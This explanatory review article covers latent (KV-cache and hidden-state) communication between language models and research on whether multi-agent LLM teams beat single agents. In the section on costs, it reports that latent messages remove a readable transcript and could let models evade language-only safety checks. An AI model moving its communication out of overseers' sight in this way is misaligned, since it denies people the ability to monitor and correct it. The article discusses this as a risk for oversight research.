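An observer sees only the states H and must infer the thoughts Z behind them. This is difficult because the observer could mix several thoughts together and adjust f so that it still produces the same H. Zheng and colleagues rule out many such mixtures by looking for the explanation with the fewest links between thoughts and states.

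In the airport example, the true explanation has four links, two for each model. Suppose the observer replaces speed with a mixture, speed plus punctuality. The first model still depends on speed but not on punctuality, and the observer can now get speed only by subtracting punctuality from the mixture. The first model therefore needs links to luggage, the mixture and punctuality, while the second needs links to the mixture and punctuality. This explanation has five links instead of four, so the observer prefers the original.

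Zheng and colleagues state three theorems about what the observer can recover. For any two models:

1. The thoughts they share can't be mixed up with the thoughts that only one of them has.
2. One model's private thoughts can't be mixed up with any of the other model's thoughts.
3. The observer can find out which thoughts affect which parts of the models' states, though not what order the thoughts were originally listed in.

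The theorems assume that f is smooth and that different thoughts always produce different states. They also assume that the data vary enough to reveal every link, and that the observer's explanation reproduces the full distribution of states with as few links as possible. Most basically, they assume that the states come from a list of thoughts, but they can't show that this is true of a language model.

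Even then, the observer may not recover each thought separately. If both models also took cost into account, the first theorem would guarantee that the observer could separate speed and cost from luggage, but not from each other. A third model that took speed but not cost into account would help the observer separate those two.

The second theorem also seems to need more than its stated assumptions. Suppose the observer replaces luggage with luggage plus speed. The first model then depends on this mixture and on speed, which is still only two links, so the mixture isn't ruled out. The theorem counts links to each individual number in a model's state, so it would rule out the mixture if one of those numbers responded to luggage but not to speed, but the assumptions don't guarantee such a number.

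Zheng and colleagues train a network to compress the models' states into a short list of thoughts and then rebuild the states from that list. A penalty in training favours few links between thoughts and states. Each model receives only the thoughts linked to its own state, weighted by how many models share them. A second network turns these thoughts into a few extra vectors at the start of the model's input.

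By that rule, the model that recommended a car would receive the considerations of luggage and speed but not punctuality. This may keep out distractions, but the method also doesn't pass on a consideration that only one model has thought of. The models can still learn about it from one another's written answers.

### What it costs

The first drawback of exchanging KV caches is their size. A text of 40,960 tokens, the longest Qwen3-8B's configuration allows, takes up about 88 kilobytes as tokens and 6 gigabytes as a KV cache. At one megabit per second, roughly the rate Gietelink Oldenziel thought plausible for AIs, sending the cache for a single token would take 1.2 seconds. That is 25,000 times the rate of speech, but sending a text's cache could still take longer than reading the text aloud.

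Two copies of a model on the same chip can read the cache from shared memory instead of sending it. Copies on different chips can send only part of the cache. The method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of one well-chosen layer, which would cut the size by 97 percent for a model with 36 equal layers.

Latent messages also tie a team to particular models. The program needs access to the models' internal numbers, which companies usually don't provide when they offer a model only as an online service. If each translator works in one direction between two models, ten different models need 90 translators to all communicate with each other. The translators can be large. Fu and colleagues trained one with 478 million weights for a receiver with about 600 million. Replacing a model with a new version would probably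 require retraining its translators, while a message in English can go to any model that reads English.

The most serious drawback for anyone supervising such a team is the loss of a transcript that people can read. When models exchange text, the messages also serve as a record of what each one sent the others. Du and colleagues acknowledge that latent messages make it harder to monitor a team and find its mistakes, and that models could in theory use them to evade safety checks that cover only language.

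A program can convert a hidden state into word probabilities and list the most likely words, but this loses much of the information that latent communication is meant to preserve. If the list for one of the planner's latent thoughts began with "hour" and "minutes", a reader couldn't tell whether the planner was adding the 85 minutes or subtracting them. Text is also an incomplete record, because a model computes much that it never writes, but people can at least compare a written plan with what the receiver then does.

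Liu thinks the field has settled on a compromise that uses text wherever people need to check the work and internal states for the steps in between. In the train example, the record would contain only the question and the answer. If the answer were "8:15", the record wouldn't show whether the planner had subtracted the 85 minutes or the solver had misused a good plan.

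## Does the receiving model use what it is sent?

Researchers usually judge latent communication by comparing how many questions a model answers correctly with another model's internal states, with text, or with no help. Most methods do well by this measure. Ramesh and Li, in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, passed hidden states between models and report improvements of up to 27 percent over text on coordination games and reasoning tests, with less than a quarter of the computation. Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues report in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) that LatentMAS raised average accuracy by 2.8 to 4.6 percentage points over text and was about four times as fast. Khare mixed two models' caches without training and gained up to 8.6 points, sometimes beating both models.

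Chen and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing six sender–receiver pairs of Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights on six sets of questions. When only the sender saw the question, translated caches beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, receivers got 82 to 91 percent right from caches and 19 to 57 percent from text. Receivers that never saw the question could not have scored this well unless the messages had content. But a text sender could have copied the question word for word, so the gap partly reflects what the senders happened to write.

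When both models saw the question, receivers still did better with caches than with text on the three kinds of question used to train the translators. On competition maths, the advantage was 6 to 22.4 points. Receivers did better with text on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test that the translators had not been trained on.

### Swapping the messages

If both models have the question, a higher score doesn't show that the receiver used the message. The interface might have improved the receiver in some general way. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, separate the two possibilities by asking the receiver each question under three conditions:

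1. It gets the message that the sender produced for this question (the right message).
2. It gets a message that the sender produced for a different question in the same test (a wrong message).
3. It gets no message.

To assign the wrong messages, they shuffle the whole set so that every question gets one message and none gets its own. The interface stays the same. They then calculate two numbers:

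system gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy alone

pairing gain = accuracy with the right message − accuracy with a wrong message

Suppose a receiver answers 40 percent of questions correctly alone, 55 percent with messages about the same question, and 54 percent with messages about a different question. The system gain is 15 points but the pairing gain is only 1, so nearly all of the improvement would have happened whichever question the sender had read.

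Real systems turned out to be much like this. These are results for Cache-to-Cache, with a sender of 0.5 billion weights and a receiver of 0.6 billion, and for LatentMAS with copies of Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Test | System gain | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 12.29 | −0.47 |
| Cache-to-Cache | OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 13.40 | 0.00 |
| Cache-to-Cache | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 15.44 | 0.42 |
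| LatentMAS | ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4.86 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues also tested LatentMAS on GSM8K, and there too the pairing gain was no more than 0.60.

If the content of the message hardly matters, a more capable sender shouldn't help much. Wu and colleagues used Cache-to-Cache to pair the same receiver of 0.5 billion weights with increasingly large senders. The best sender alone scored 29.85 points higher than the weakest on MMLU-Redux, but it raised the whole system's accuracy by only 3.54 points.

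The table's Cache-to-Cache figures come from the translator that its creators released for two very small models. Wu and colleagues also trained their own translators, and the pairing gains were again mostly small, averaging 1.31 points across all their tests. But the receiver nearly always did worse with these translators than with no message, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method could work at its best.

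### How a wrong message can help

Because Cache-to-Cache's translator also takes the receiver's own cache as input, it can learn to improve that cache regardless of what the sender supplies. The receiver in the table scored only 30.63 percent on MMLU-Redux by itself, while guessing among four options would score about 25 percent. A score that low leaves a lot of room for improvement through general fixes, such as making the model weigh the options instead of favouring one letter.

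To measure this effect, Wu and colleagues ran the translator on five messages for other questions and gave the receiver the average of the results. Averaging removes much of what is particular to any one message. The receiver still answered 41.23 percent of questions correctly, compared with 42.92 percent when it received the right message.

LatentMAS has no trained translator, so something else must explain its gains. A plan for the wrong problem may still work as an example and prompt the solver to reason step by step. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's score on medical exam questions fell by only 0.4 points when they swapped its LatentMAS cache for one from another question. Setting every number in the cache to zero lowered its score by 14.7 points. The zeros themselves may have caused some of that drop, since a cache full of zeros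 is not the same as no cache.

A total can also conceal effects that pull in opposite directions. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, split LatentMAS's system gain into the part that a wrong message also produces and the pairing gain:

| Model and test | System gain | Also produced by a wrong message | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
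| Qwen3-8B, school maths | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, competition maths | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

Messages seemed not to affect the smaller model on school maths because a harmful effect and a helpful one nearly cancelled out. But Zhang and Emu used only 40 to 100 questions per row. Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions and five runs, and found a pairing gain on school maths of 1.52 points for Qwen3-4B and zero for Qwen3-8B.

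Even a pairing gain doesn't prove that a second model was useful. Zhang and Emu also let the receiver generate a latent message for itself, using the same amount of computation. On school maths, Qwen3-4B did slightly better with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference was within the margin of error.

*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports a similar result from a more drastic change, cutting off all transfer between the models. Accuracy on maths and science stayed about the same or improved. On programming tasks, latent messages did improve on a single model, but written messages helped much more.

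### Sending a draft answer

Wu and colleagues then built a method meant to have a high pairing gain. Draft-KV changes both the message and the training.

A cache of the question alone contains none of the work the model does while answering, because the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as it writes. In Draft-KV, the sender first writes a draft answer, and the interface passes on only the keys and values of the draft's tokens. If asked for the capital of Australia, the sender might write "It is Canberra, since the government sits there", and the message would be the numbers the model computed for those words. When Wu and colleagues sent the question's cache through the same kind of interface instead, the pairing gain on ARC-Challenge fell from 45.90 points to 0.17.

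The receiver keeps its own cache and consults the message as a separate memory. Both models' weights stay fixed. Only the interface learns, and it has about a million weights. Training has three stages:

1. The receiver has to reproduce a text that the sender has processed. It sees only the message and a standard instruction, and each text includes a unique key, so it can't get by on guesswork.
2. The receiver has to answer requests using the sender's draft, which may be wrong.
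3. The receiver has to answer multiple-choice science questions, and training discourages wrong messages from doing harm.

The third stage is needed because there are two ways to get a high pairing gain. The right message can help, or a wrong one can hurt:

pairing gain = system gain + (accuracy alone − accuracy with a wrong message).

An interface that made the receiver believe anything would score well by the second route. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues minimise

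N(right) + 0.1 × max(0, N(wrong) − N(none) − 0.1),

where N measures how improbable the receiver finds the correct answer under each condition. The second part is zero unless a wrong message makes the correct answer noticeably less probable than it would be with no message.

With Qwen3-8B as the sender, a receiver with 0.5 billion weights answered 78.04 percent of MMLU-Redux questions correctly when given the right message, 36.40 percent when given a wrong one and 37.45 percent alone. Of the 41.64-point pairing gain, 40.59 points come from the right message helping and only 1.05 from the wrong one hurting, so this receiver clearly uses what it is sent.

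Whether it needs an internal state for that is less clear. Wu and colleagues also recorded how the sender did alone and how the receiver did when it read the same draft as text. These are the scores on MMLU-Redux for two receivers with the same sender:

| | Receiver with 0.5 billion weights | Receiver with 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.45 | 71.64 |
| Sender alone | 75.04 | 75.04 |
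| Receiver with the draft as text | 72.05 | 78.96 |
| Receiver with the right latent message | 78.04 | 79.94 |
| Receiver with a wrong latent message | 36.40 | 70.44 |

Most of the small receiver's improvement comes from passing on the sender's answer. Using the sender's answer directly, without the receiver, would have scored 75.04 percent. The scoring may also explain part of the last three points. The sender had to write an answer that the researchers could extract from its draft, while they always scored the receiver on whichever option it gave the highest probability.

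Across seven pairs of models and five sets of questions, Draft-KV beat text in 33 of 35 tests, by 5.85 points on average. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that internal states keep information that the written draft loses. But the interface had been trained to use drafts, while the receiver that read text had not. With the same 8-billion-weight sender, Draft-KV's average lead over text across the five sets was also larger for the small receiver (8.1 points) than for the larger one (2.1 points). This could be because the small model is bad at using written advice.

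Text also conveyed most of the benefit of a stronger sender. When the sender grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights, the small receiver's average system gain rose by 32.6 points with Draft-KV, 30.2 with text and 1.4 with Cache-to-Cache.

### When the models know different things

Wu and colleagues also used questions that require several facts, such as those in HotpotQA, and randomly divided the facts between the two models. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Working alone on HotpotQA, the small receiver got 32.28 percent right and the 8-billion-weight sender got 35.21 percent. Together they got 42.48 percent with Draft-KV, but 34.59 percent when the receiver read the draft as text.

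Draft-KV beat text in all 14 tests of this kind, by 6.41 points on average, but in seven of them one of the models would have done better alone. With the weakest sender, the right message cut the receiver's HotpotQA score from 32.28 to 21.91 percent, a system gain of −10.37 points. A wrong message cut it to 14.47 percent. The pairing gain was therefore 7.44 points, so the receiver was using the message even though it lowered the score. The average system gain over the 14 tests was 2.51 points, compared with 24.24 when both models saw the same question.

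Cheng and colleagues divided the knowledge completely between sender and receiver. The sender got a list of four made-up names, each paired with a made-up code word. The receiver saw one code word and had to pick the matching name. With LatentMAS's caches, Qwen3-8B was right in all 1,500 trials. With the cache of an irrelevant list, it was right about a quarter of the time. With the cache of another question's list, it gave the answer that fitted the wrong list in about 64 percent of trials, so it was clearly using the cache.

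On ordinary maths and science questions that the receiver could solve unaided, the same method had pairing gains between −0.44 and 1.52 points for Qwen3 models of three sizes. This largely explains why studies of latent communication seem to disagree, since a cache can transmit facts perfectly and still add almost nothing for a receiver that already has them.

Other methods did worse on the code-word test. One that sends the cache of only 11 of the model's 36 layers scored 31.6 percent with the right list and 22.6 percent with the wrong one. Cache-to-Cache, this time with a sender of 7 billion weights and a receiver of 8 billion, scored 23.0 percent with the right list and 22.7 percent with the wrong one. It is designed for two models that read the same text, so this test is outside its purpose.

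Rossi and colleagues had three copies of a model read different Wikipedia pages, at least 40,000 tokens each, and a fourth combine their findings. Each copy sent the parts of its text that seemed most relevant to the question. Across four families of models, this scored 7.3 to 20.7 points higher than sending written reports. When the copies used an unrelated question to choose what to send, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 46 to 23 percent. But Rossi and colleagues point out that the copies could send the selected parts as ordinary text tokens. Much of the advantage may therefore come from quoting the sources at length instead of summarising them.

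In a test by Chen and colleagues, two senders read documents before anyone had asked a question, and a third model later answered from their translated caches. The third model got 55.97 percent exactly right on HotpotQA, while a single model that read all the documents as text got 35.88 percent. It is surprising that the model with second-hand information did better, but training may explain it. The translator had been trained on this task and the model that read the text had not, and an exact-match score depends partly on how the answer is phrased. Swapping the messages would show how much of the lead came from training, because the effects of training would remain whichever message was sent.

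### Add a cache, replace a hidden state

How a state enters the receiver also affects whether the receiver can use it. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, compared four options: a KV cache or a hidden state, which either replaces the receiver's own or sits alongside it. The sender read a passage that contained the answer to a question. The receiver, usually a copy with the same 1.5 billion weights, read the passage with the answer blanked out. These are the best results for each option:

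| | KV cache (200 questions) | Hidden states (89 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the receiver's own | 0% | 74.2% |
| Add alongside the receiver's own | 69.5% | 43.8% |

The receiver got 18 percent of the 200 questions right with the blanked passage alone and 66.5 percent with the full passage. Adding the cache to the blanked passage raised the score to 55.5 percent with no training. With some training of the receiver's attention, the score rose to 69.5 percent, about the same as with the full passage.

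The zero for replacement comes from a very mild substitution, in which Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's keys with the most similar keys it had produced while reading other texts. They attribute the failure to the way attention weights each token by comparing its key with the others, so that a small error can give the wrong token more weight than the right one. A hidden state enters the next layer without this comparison, and small errors in it don't grow.

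Replacing hidden states worked less well than the table suggests, because the 89 questions are only those that the receiver could answer from the full passage. Over all 120 questions in that experiment, replacement got 56.7 percent right, compared with 20 percent for the blanked passage and 74.2 percent for the full one, so it recovered about two-thirds of the benefit of seeing the answer. The researchers also supplied the right positions in the text and picked the best layer, both of which two models would have to find on their own.

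To test larger groups, Deng and colleagues gave the receiver several caches at once, only one of which contained the answer. The trained receiver's accuracy was 78.5 percent with one cache and 39.5 percent with eight. When none of the eight caches contained the answer, it still got nearly a quarter right. The trained receiver could also read caches from a version of its model tuned to follow instructions, but not from versions tuned for programming or maths.

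Nothing Deng and colleagues tried worked between different families of models. Wu and colleagues found otherwise with Draft-KV: messages from a Llama sender raised the small Qwen receiver's score on MMLU-Redux from 37.45 to 64.67 percent, while a wrong message gave 35.90 percent. The results probably differ because of training. Deng and colleagues fitted a fixed conversion between the models on 40 passages and then trained the receiver's attention on 200, whereas Wu and colleagues trained Draft-KV's interface on a large collection of conversations.

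Researchers also disagree about whether latent messages can beat text at all. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Markus Wenzel in which latent messages matched text but never exceeded it. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) presents evidence that hidden messages affected the answers of Dream-7B, a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. The paper leaves a matched test against text for later. Its interfaces also gave no detectable benefit on tasks they hadn't been trained on, while Draft-KV's did.

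### Would larger models gain more?

All of these message swaps used models with at most 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Rossi and colleagues tried a model with 32 billion, but only to see how well a sender picks out relevant evidence. When the larger model could send only an eighth of what it had read, it kept 93 percent of the evidence, compared with 68 percent for a model with 1.7 billion weights. They didn't test whether a receiver of that size would answer better.

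The receiver's size made little difference within the range that researchers have tested. In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights all read code words from a cache almost perfectly, and all gained little or nothing from the right cache on ordinary questions. A larger receiver could solve more problems unaided and would probably read written messages better, so it might gain even less from latent messages about a question it can already see. It would still need a message to learn a made-up code word that only the sender had read.

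## Do teams of AI agents do better than one agent?

Experiments on latent communication mostly link one sender to one receiver, and engineers control what passes between them. In most AI teams in use, by contrast, each member is a language model that can take many steps and use tools such as web search, and the members coordinate by writing to each other.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think future AI teams could do without much of the hierarchy that human organisations need because people communicate slowly. Copies of one AI system could share a goal and exchange information very fast. A central planner could then collect what they all know and direct them itself, as if a chief executive could talk to every employee.

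It is less clear that a team of identical models would be cleverer than one of them alone. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from combining different specialists' skills. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open research question how much identical models can gain beyond working in parallel. They note that today's AI teams often gain from parallel work rather than from specialising.

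### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The best of the nine models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The teams had one of four structures:

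1. Independent: members work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
2. Centralised: a coordinator hands out subtasks and checks the results.
3. Decentralised: members debate with each other directly.
4. Hybrid: members have a coordinator and can also message each other.

These are the average scores, in percent, for single agents and two of the team structures:

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
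|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among a team. One member can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. Crafting can't be divided this way because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one member, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting needed its own member, since looking up the recipe takes a moment and every member could see the inventory.

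Coordination also left fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. With an average budget of 4,800 tokens per task, a single agent had about 670 tokens per turn, a centralised team 170 and a hybrid team 110.

On financial analysis, most of the gain came from parallel work alone. Independent teams, whose members never communicated, scored about 20 points more than a single agent, and a coordinator added only 8 more. On web research, a coordinator added 11 points, but that only brought the team level with one agent.

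Extra communication did not keep helping. Hybrid teams took 60 percent more turns than centralised teams but scored about the same overall. Kim and colleagues also report that success levels off at around 0.4 messages per turn. That plateau is weak evidence of a limit, because only three of the structures exchanged messages, and hybrid teams sent fewer per turn than the other two.

The researchers suggest a rule of thumb that using a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. Single agents exceeded that rate on the crafting tasks, which were also sequential, so either fact could explain why teams did badly on them. But room for improvement isn't enough to make a team useful. Single agents scored almost the same on terminal tasks as on financial analysis, and a coordinator helped only with financial analysis. The study used only six sets of tasks,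 so most of its finer statistical patterns are also uncertain.

Larger teams brought mixed results. When Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, although total token use kept rising as teams grew.

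### One agent with the whole budget

A team usually does more computing than one agent, so it may score higher for that reason alone. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure that allows for this:

collaboration gain = team's performance ÷ best performance of one agent with the same budget.

A value above 1 means working as a team helped. By this measure, Kim's centralised teams scored about 1.8 on financial analysis and 0.5 on crafting. The average across all tasks and structures was almost exactly 1.

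Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect no gain when one agent can read everything. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has read, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Write I(Y; C) for the number of bits that C reveals about Y. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

because processing a text can't add information about the answer that wasn't in the text. A single agent could also write the team's messages for itself and then answer as the team would have.

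The argument assumes that the agent makes perfect use of C. Real models can lose track of long or confusing texts, so a team that filters the material first might do better. The argument also doesn't cover cases where each member has seen something different and no one agent has read it all.

To test the argument, Tran and Kiela gave four models questions that require linking several facts. They capped the number of tokens that a single agent or a whole team could use for thinking. With 1,000 tokens, single agents got an average of 41.8 percent right, compared with 38.8 percent for teams that debated and 37.9 percent for teams that worked through the steps in sequence. With 10,000 tokens, the debating teams nearly matched the single agents, at 42.0 percent compared with 42.6 percent. Teams did better than single agents with 100 tokens, but that was too few for either to reason usefully.

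The sequential team also beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the text's tokens with random ones. The single agent was still ahead at 30 percent, and it stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

How members share their work matters too. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they work. It divides each proof into smaller goals, and the agents working on them can build on each other's results. Giving extra computing to one such team worked better than running a second team separately, up to about 1,200 calls to the model. For agents working in sequence, that limit was about 22 calls.

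Leading laboratories rarely compare their largest runs with a single agent given the same amount of computing. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent achievements of AI, tournaments in which agents propose competing new uses for existing drugs, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. These results show what a lot of computing can do, but not whether one agent could have done the same with it. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its agents used 15 times as many tokens. According to Tran and Kiela, Anthropic attributes much of the apparent advantage of teams to the extra computing. A team may still be worth the money if it finishes sooner.

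Messages between agents also use computation. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, because one agent has to write it and another has to read it.

### When each member holds part of the answer

Communication has a clearer purpose when members start with different information. Social psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer and members can find the right one only by pooling what each knows privately.

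Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four members must choose a place of safety. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway. Each member also knows one more fact:

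- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together mean the bridge will probably flood, and the last two suggest the tunnel is unsafe. North Hill is therefore the right choice, but no member can work that out alone.

People find such tasks hard. In three of them, 12.5 percent of people chose correctly before discussion and 38.5 percent afterwards, compared with 60.4 percent when they had all the facts from the start. This fits a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), which found that groups spend much more time on facts they all know than on facts only one member knows.

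Teams of language models have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 tasks. Teams whose members each had only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. The best team, made of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 percent, compared with 98.1 percent for a single copy with all the facts. How well a model solved the problem alone did not reliably predict how well it worked in a team.

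The team members had plenty of room to write what they knew. In three of the tasks, teams of GPT-4.1 agents were right 23.3 percent of the time after 15 rounds of discussion and 13.3 percent after 20. Telling them to share all their information raised their score to 46.7 percent, but single agents given all the facts scored 73.3 percent.

Li and colleagues then changed how the members communicated in 18 tasks. The percentages of correct choices were:

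| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Members follow a short procedure | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| The program puts all of a member's facts in its first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

In the short procedure, each member spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. They then summed up the evidence and voted. The last row shows that the models could combine the facts once they had them. Their main problem was agreeing on an answer before they had shared their private facts.

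Appointing one member to disagree was less reliable. On three tasks, it raised the score of GPT-4.1 teams from 23.3 to 49.2 percent but lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash teams from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

These percentages don't measure how often ordinary teams fail in this way. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 could usually solve when it had all the facts and rarely when it didn't.

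### Asking, telling and listening

Agents can have enough bandwidth and still send the wrong kind of message. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine that one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can only report a 50 percent chance that the order and delivery match, whatever it has seen. Reporting that chance to ten decimal places would not help, but naming the connectors would show whether they match. In a test with more complicated orders, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Bahrami's pairs had a similar problem when they shared their confidence without saying how reliable it was.

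An agent can send much less if the receiver first asks for what it needs. Suppose one agent has a table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries and another needs one of them. If the first agent doesn't know which, it has to send all 1,024 bits. If the second agent asks for the entry, the question takes 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and the reply takes one.

Chu and Shen tried this with smaller tables and a limit of 64 tokens. Two Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the receiver could ask first, and 74 when the sender sent as many entries as would fit. The advantage of asking disappeared when a more compact code let the sender fit in the whole table, so in this case the limit was the channel's capacity.

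Other failures were not caused by a lack of space. The Gemma model left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, so the agent with the table had no way to tell which entry to look up. The larger Qwen model received a whole table of 1,024 entries in compact code but read off the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when given more time to reason.

*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on decisions based on real legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each decision, the researchers identified a small set of facts that were each necessary and together sufficient. Dividing those facts among a team lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving them all to one model. Success fell by another 19.9 points when members had to find their facts in the source documents.

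Allowing longer messages helped teams only up to a point. On two kinds of legal task, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 55.3 percent of the time when messages were limited to 32 tokens, and 78.6 percent when the limit was 128, roughly the length of a short paragraph. Raising the limit to 256 brought no further gain, so something other than message length was then holding the teams back.

Sometimes a coordinator asked too narrow a question, and the member often gave only part of what it knew. In other cases, members said too much. On a set of tax problems, some members had documents to read but none of the necessary facts. Teams succeeded 21.2 percent of the time when the final decision-maker saw these members' messages, and 68.9 percent when Park and colleagues removed those messages.

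Training can teach a coordinator to question all the members of its team. Park and colleagues trained a small model to coordinate, rewarding it only for the quality of the final decision. The share of problems in which it questioned every member rose from 80.6 to 100 percent, and the average score rose from 12.0 to 22.4 percent. On a different type of contract problem, it again questioned everyone, but the decisions were hardly any better.

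### Would more bandwidth have prevented the failures?

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 94.9 percent, the members failed to recover from an error, for example because they ignored a correction. In 83.4 percent, they reached agreement in a flawed way, such as by settling too early. The percentages overlap because a debate could have several faults.

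In a sample of 500 successful debates, 91.2 percent contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35 percent. But the agents failed to recover from a mistake in 37 percent of successful debates and 94 percent of failed ones. They stuck to a wrong view of the problem in 8 percent of successful debates and 60 percent of failed ones.

Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Larger teams reasoned better but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Letting agents look up evidence helped much more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. The lookups brought in information from outside the team, which a faster link between its members would not have done.

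Cemri and colleagues studied more practical systems. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they analysed more than 1,600 runs of seven systems and found 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, in an earlier version of the study, giving agents clearer roles and organising them better did not fix the problems.

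These categories don't distinguish messages that were too short from messages that nobody sent, so we can't tell from them how many failures more bandwidth would have prevented, but the experiments give a rough idea. In the legal tasks, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens cut failures by about half, from 44.7 to 21.4 percent, and raising it to 256 prevented no more. In the hidden-profile tasks, making GPT-4.1 agents state all their facts prevented about 92 percent of failures, though the agents could have stated them from the start.

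A very fast link could prevent members from leaving out facts the others need if it sent everything each member had read. Sharing everything worked for four members with a few facts each. But the tax problems show how much irrelevant messages can harm a decision, and models that received several KV caches at once also had trouble finding the useful one. A central planner that received everything from a thousand copies would still have to work out which few facts mattered.

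## If communication were free, would a team with one goal be one agent?

Experiments on today's AI teams can't show how well the best possible team could do, or whether it would still differ from a single agent. Researchers study these questions with a mathematical model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). The model describes a team that shares one goal while each member sees only part of the situation.

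*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of two robots that have to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each knows its own position but can't see the other, and a robot that tries to move may stay where it is. The robots can agree on a plan beforehand, but once they set off, each acts only on what it has seen itself.

For two members, the model has these parts:

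- S is the set of possible states of the world. On a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each robot has 100 possible positions, so there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 states.
- A₁ and A₂ are the actions open to each member, such as "move north" or "stay".
- P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that state s turns into state s′ when the members take actions a₁ and a₂.
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the score the team gets for that step. There is only one score, which both members want to be as high as possible.
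- Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the things each member might observe.
- O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the probability that the members then observe o₁ and o₂.
- T is the number of steps.

A member's policy, δ₁ or δ₂, lists an action for every sequence of observations the member might have had. The two policies together form a joint policy, whose value is the total score the team can expect from following it. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest value.

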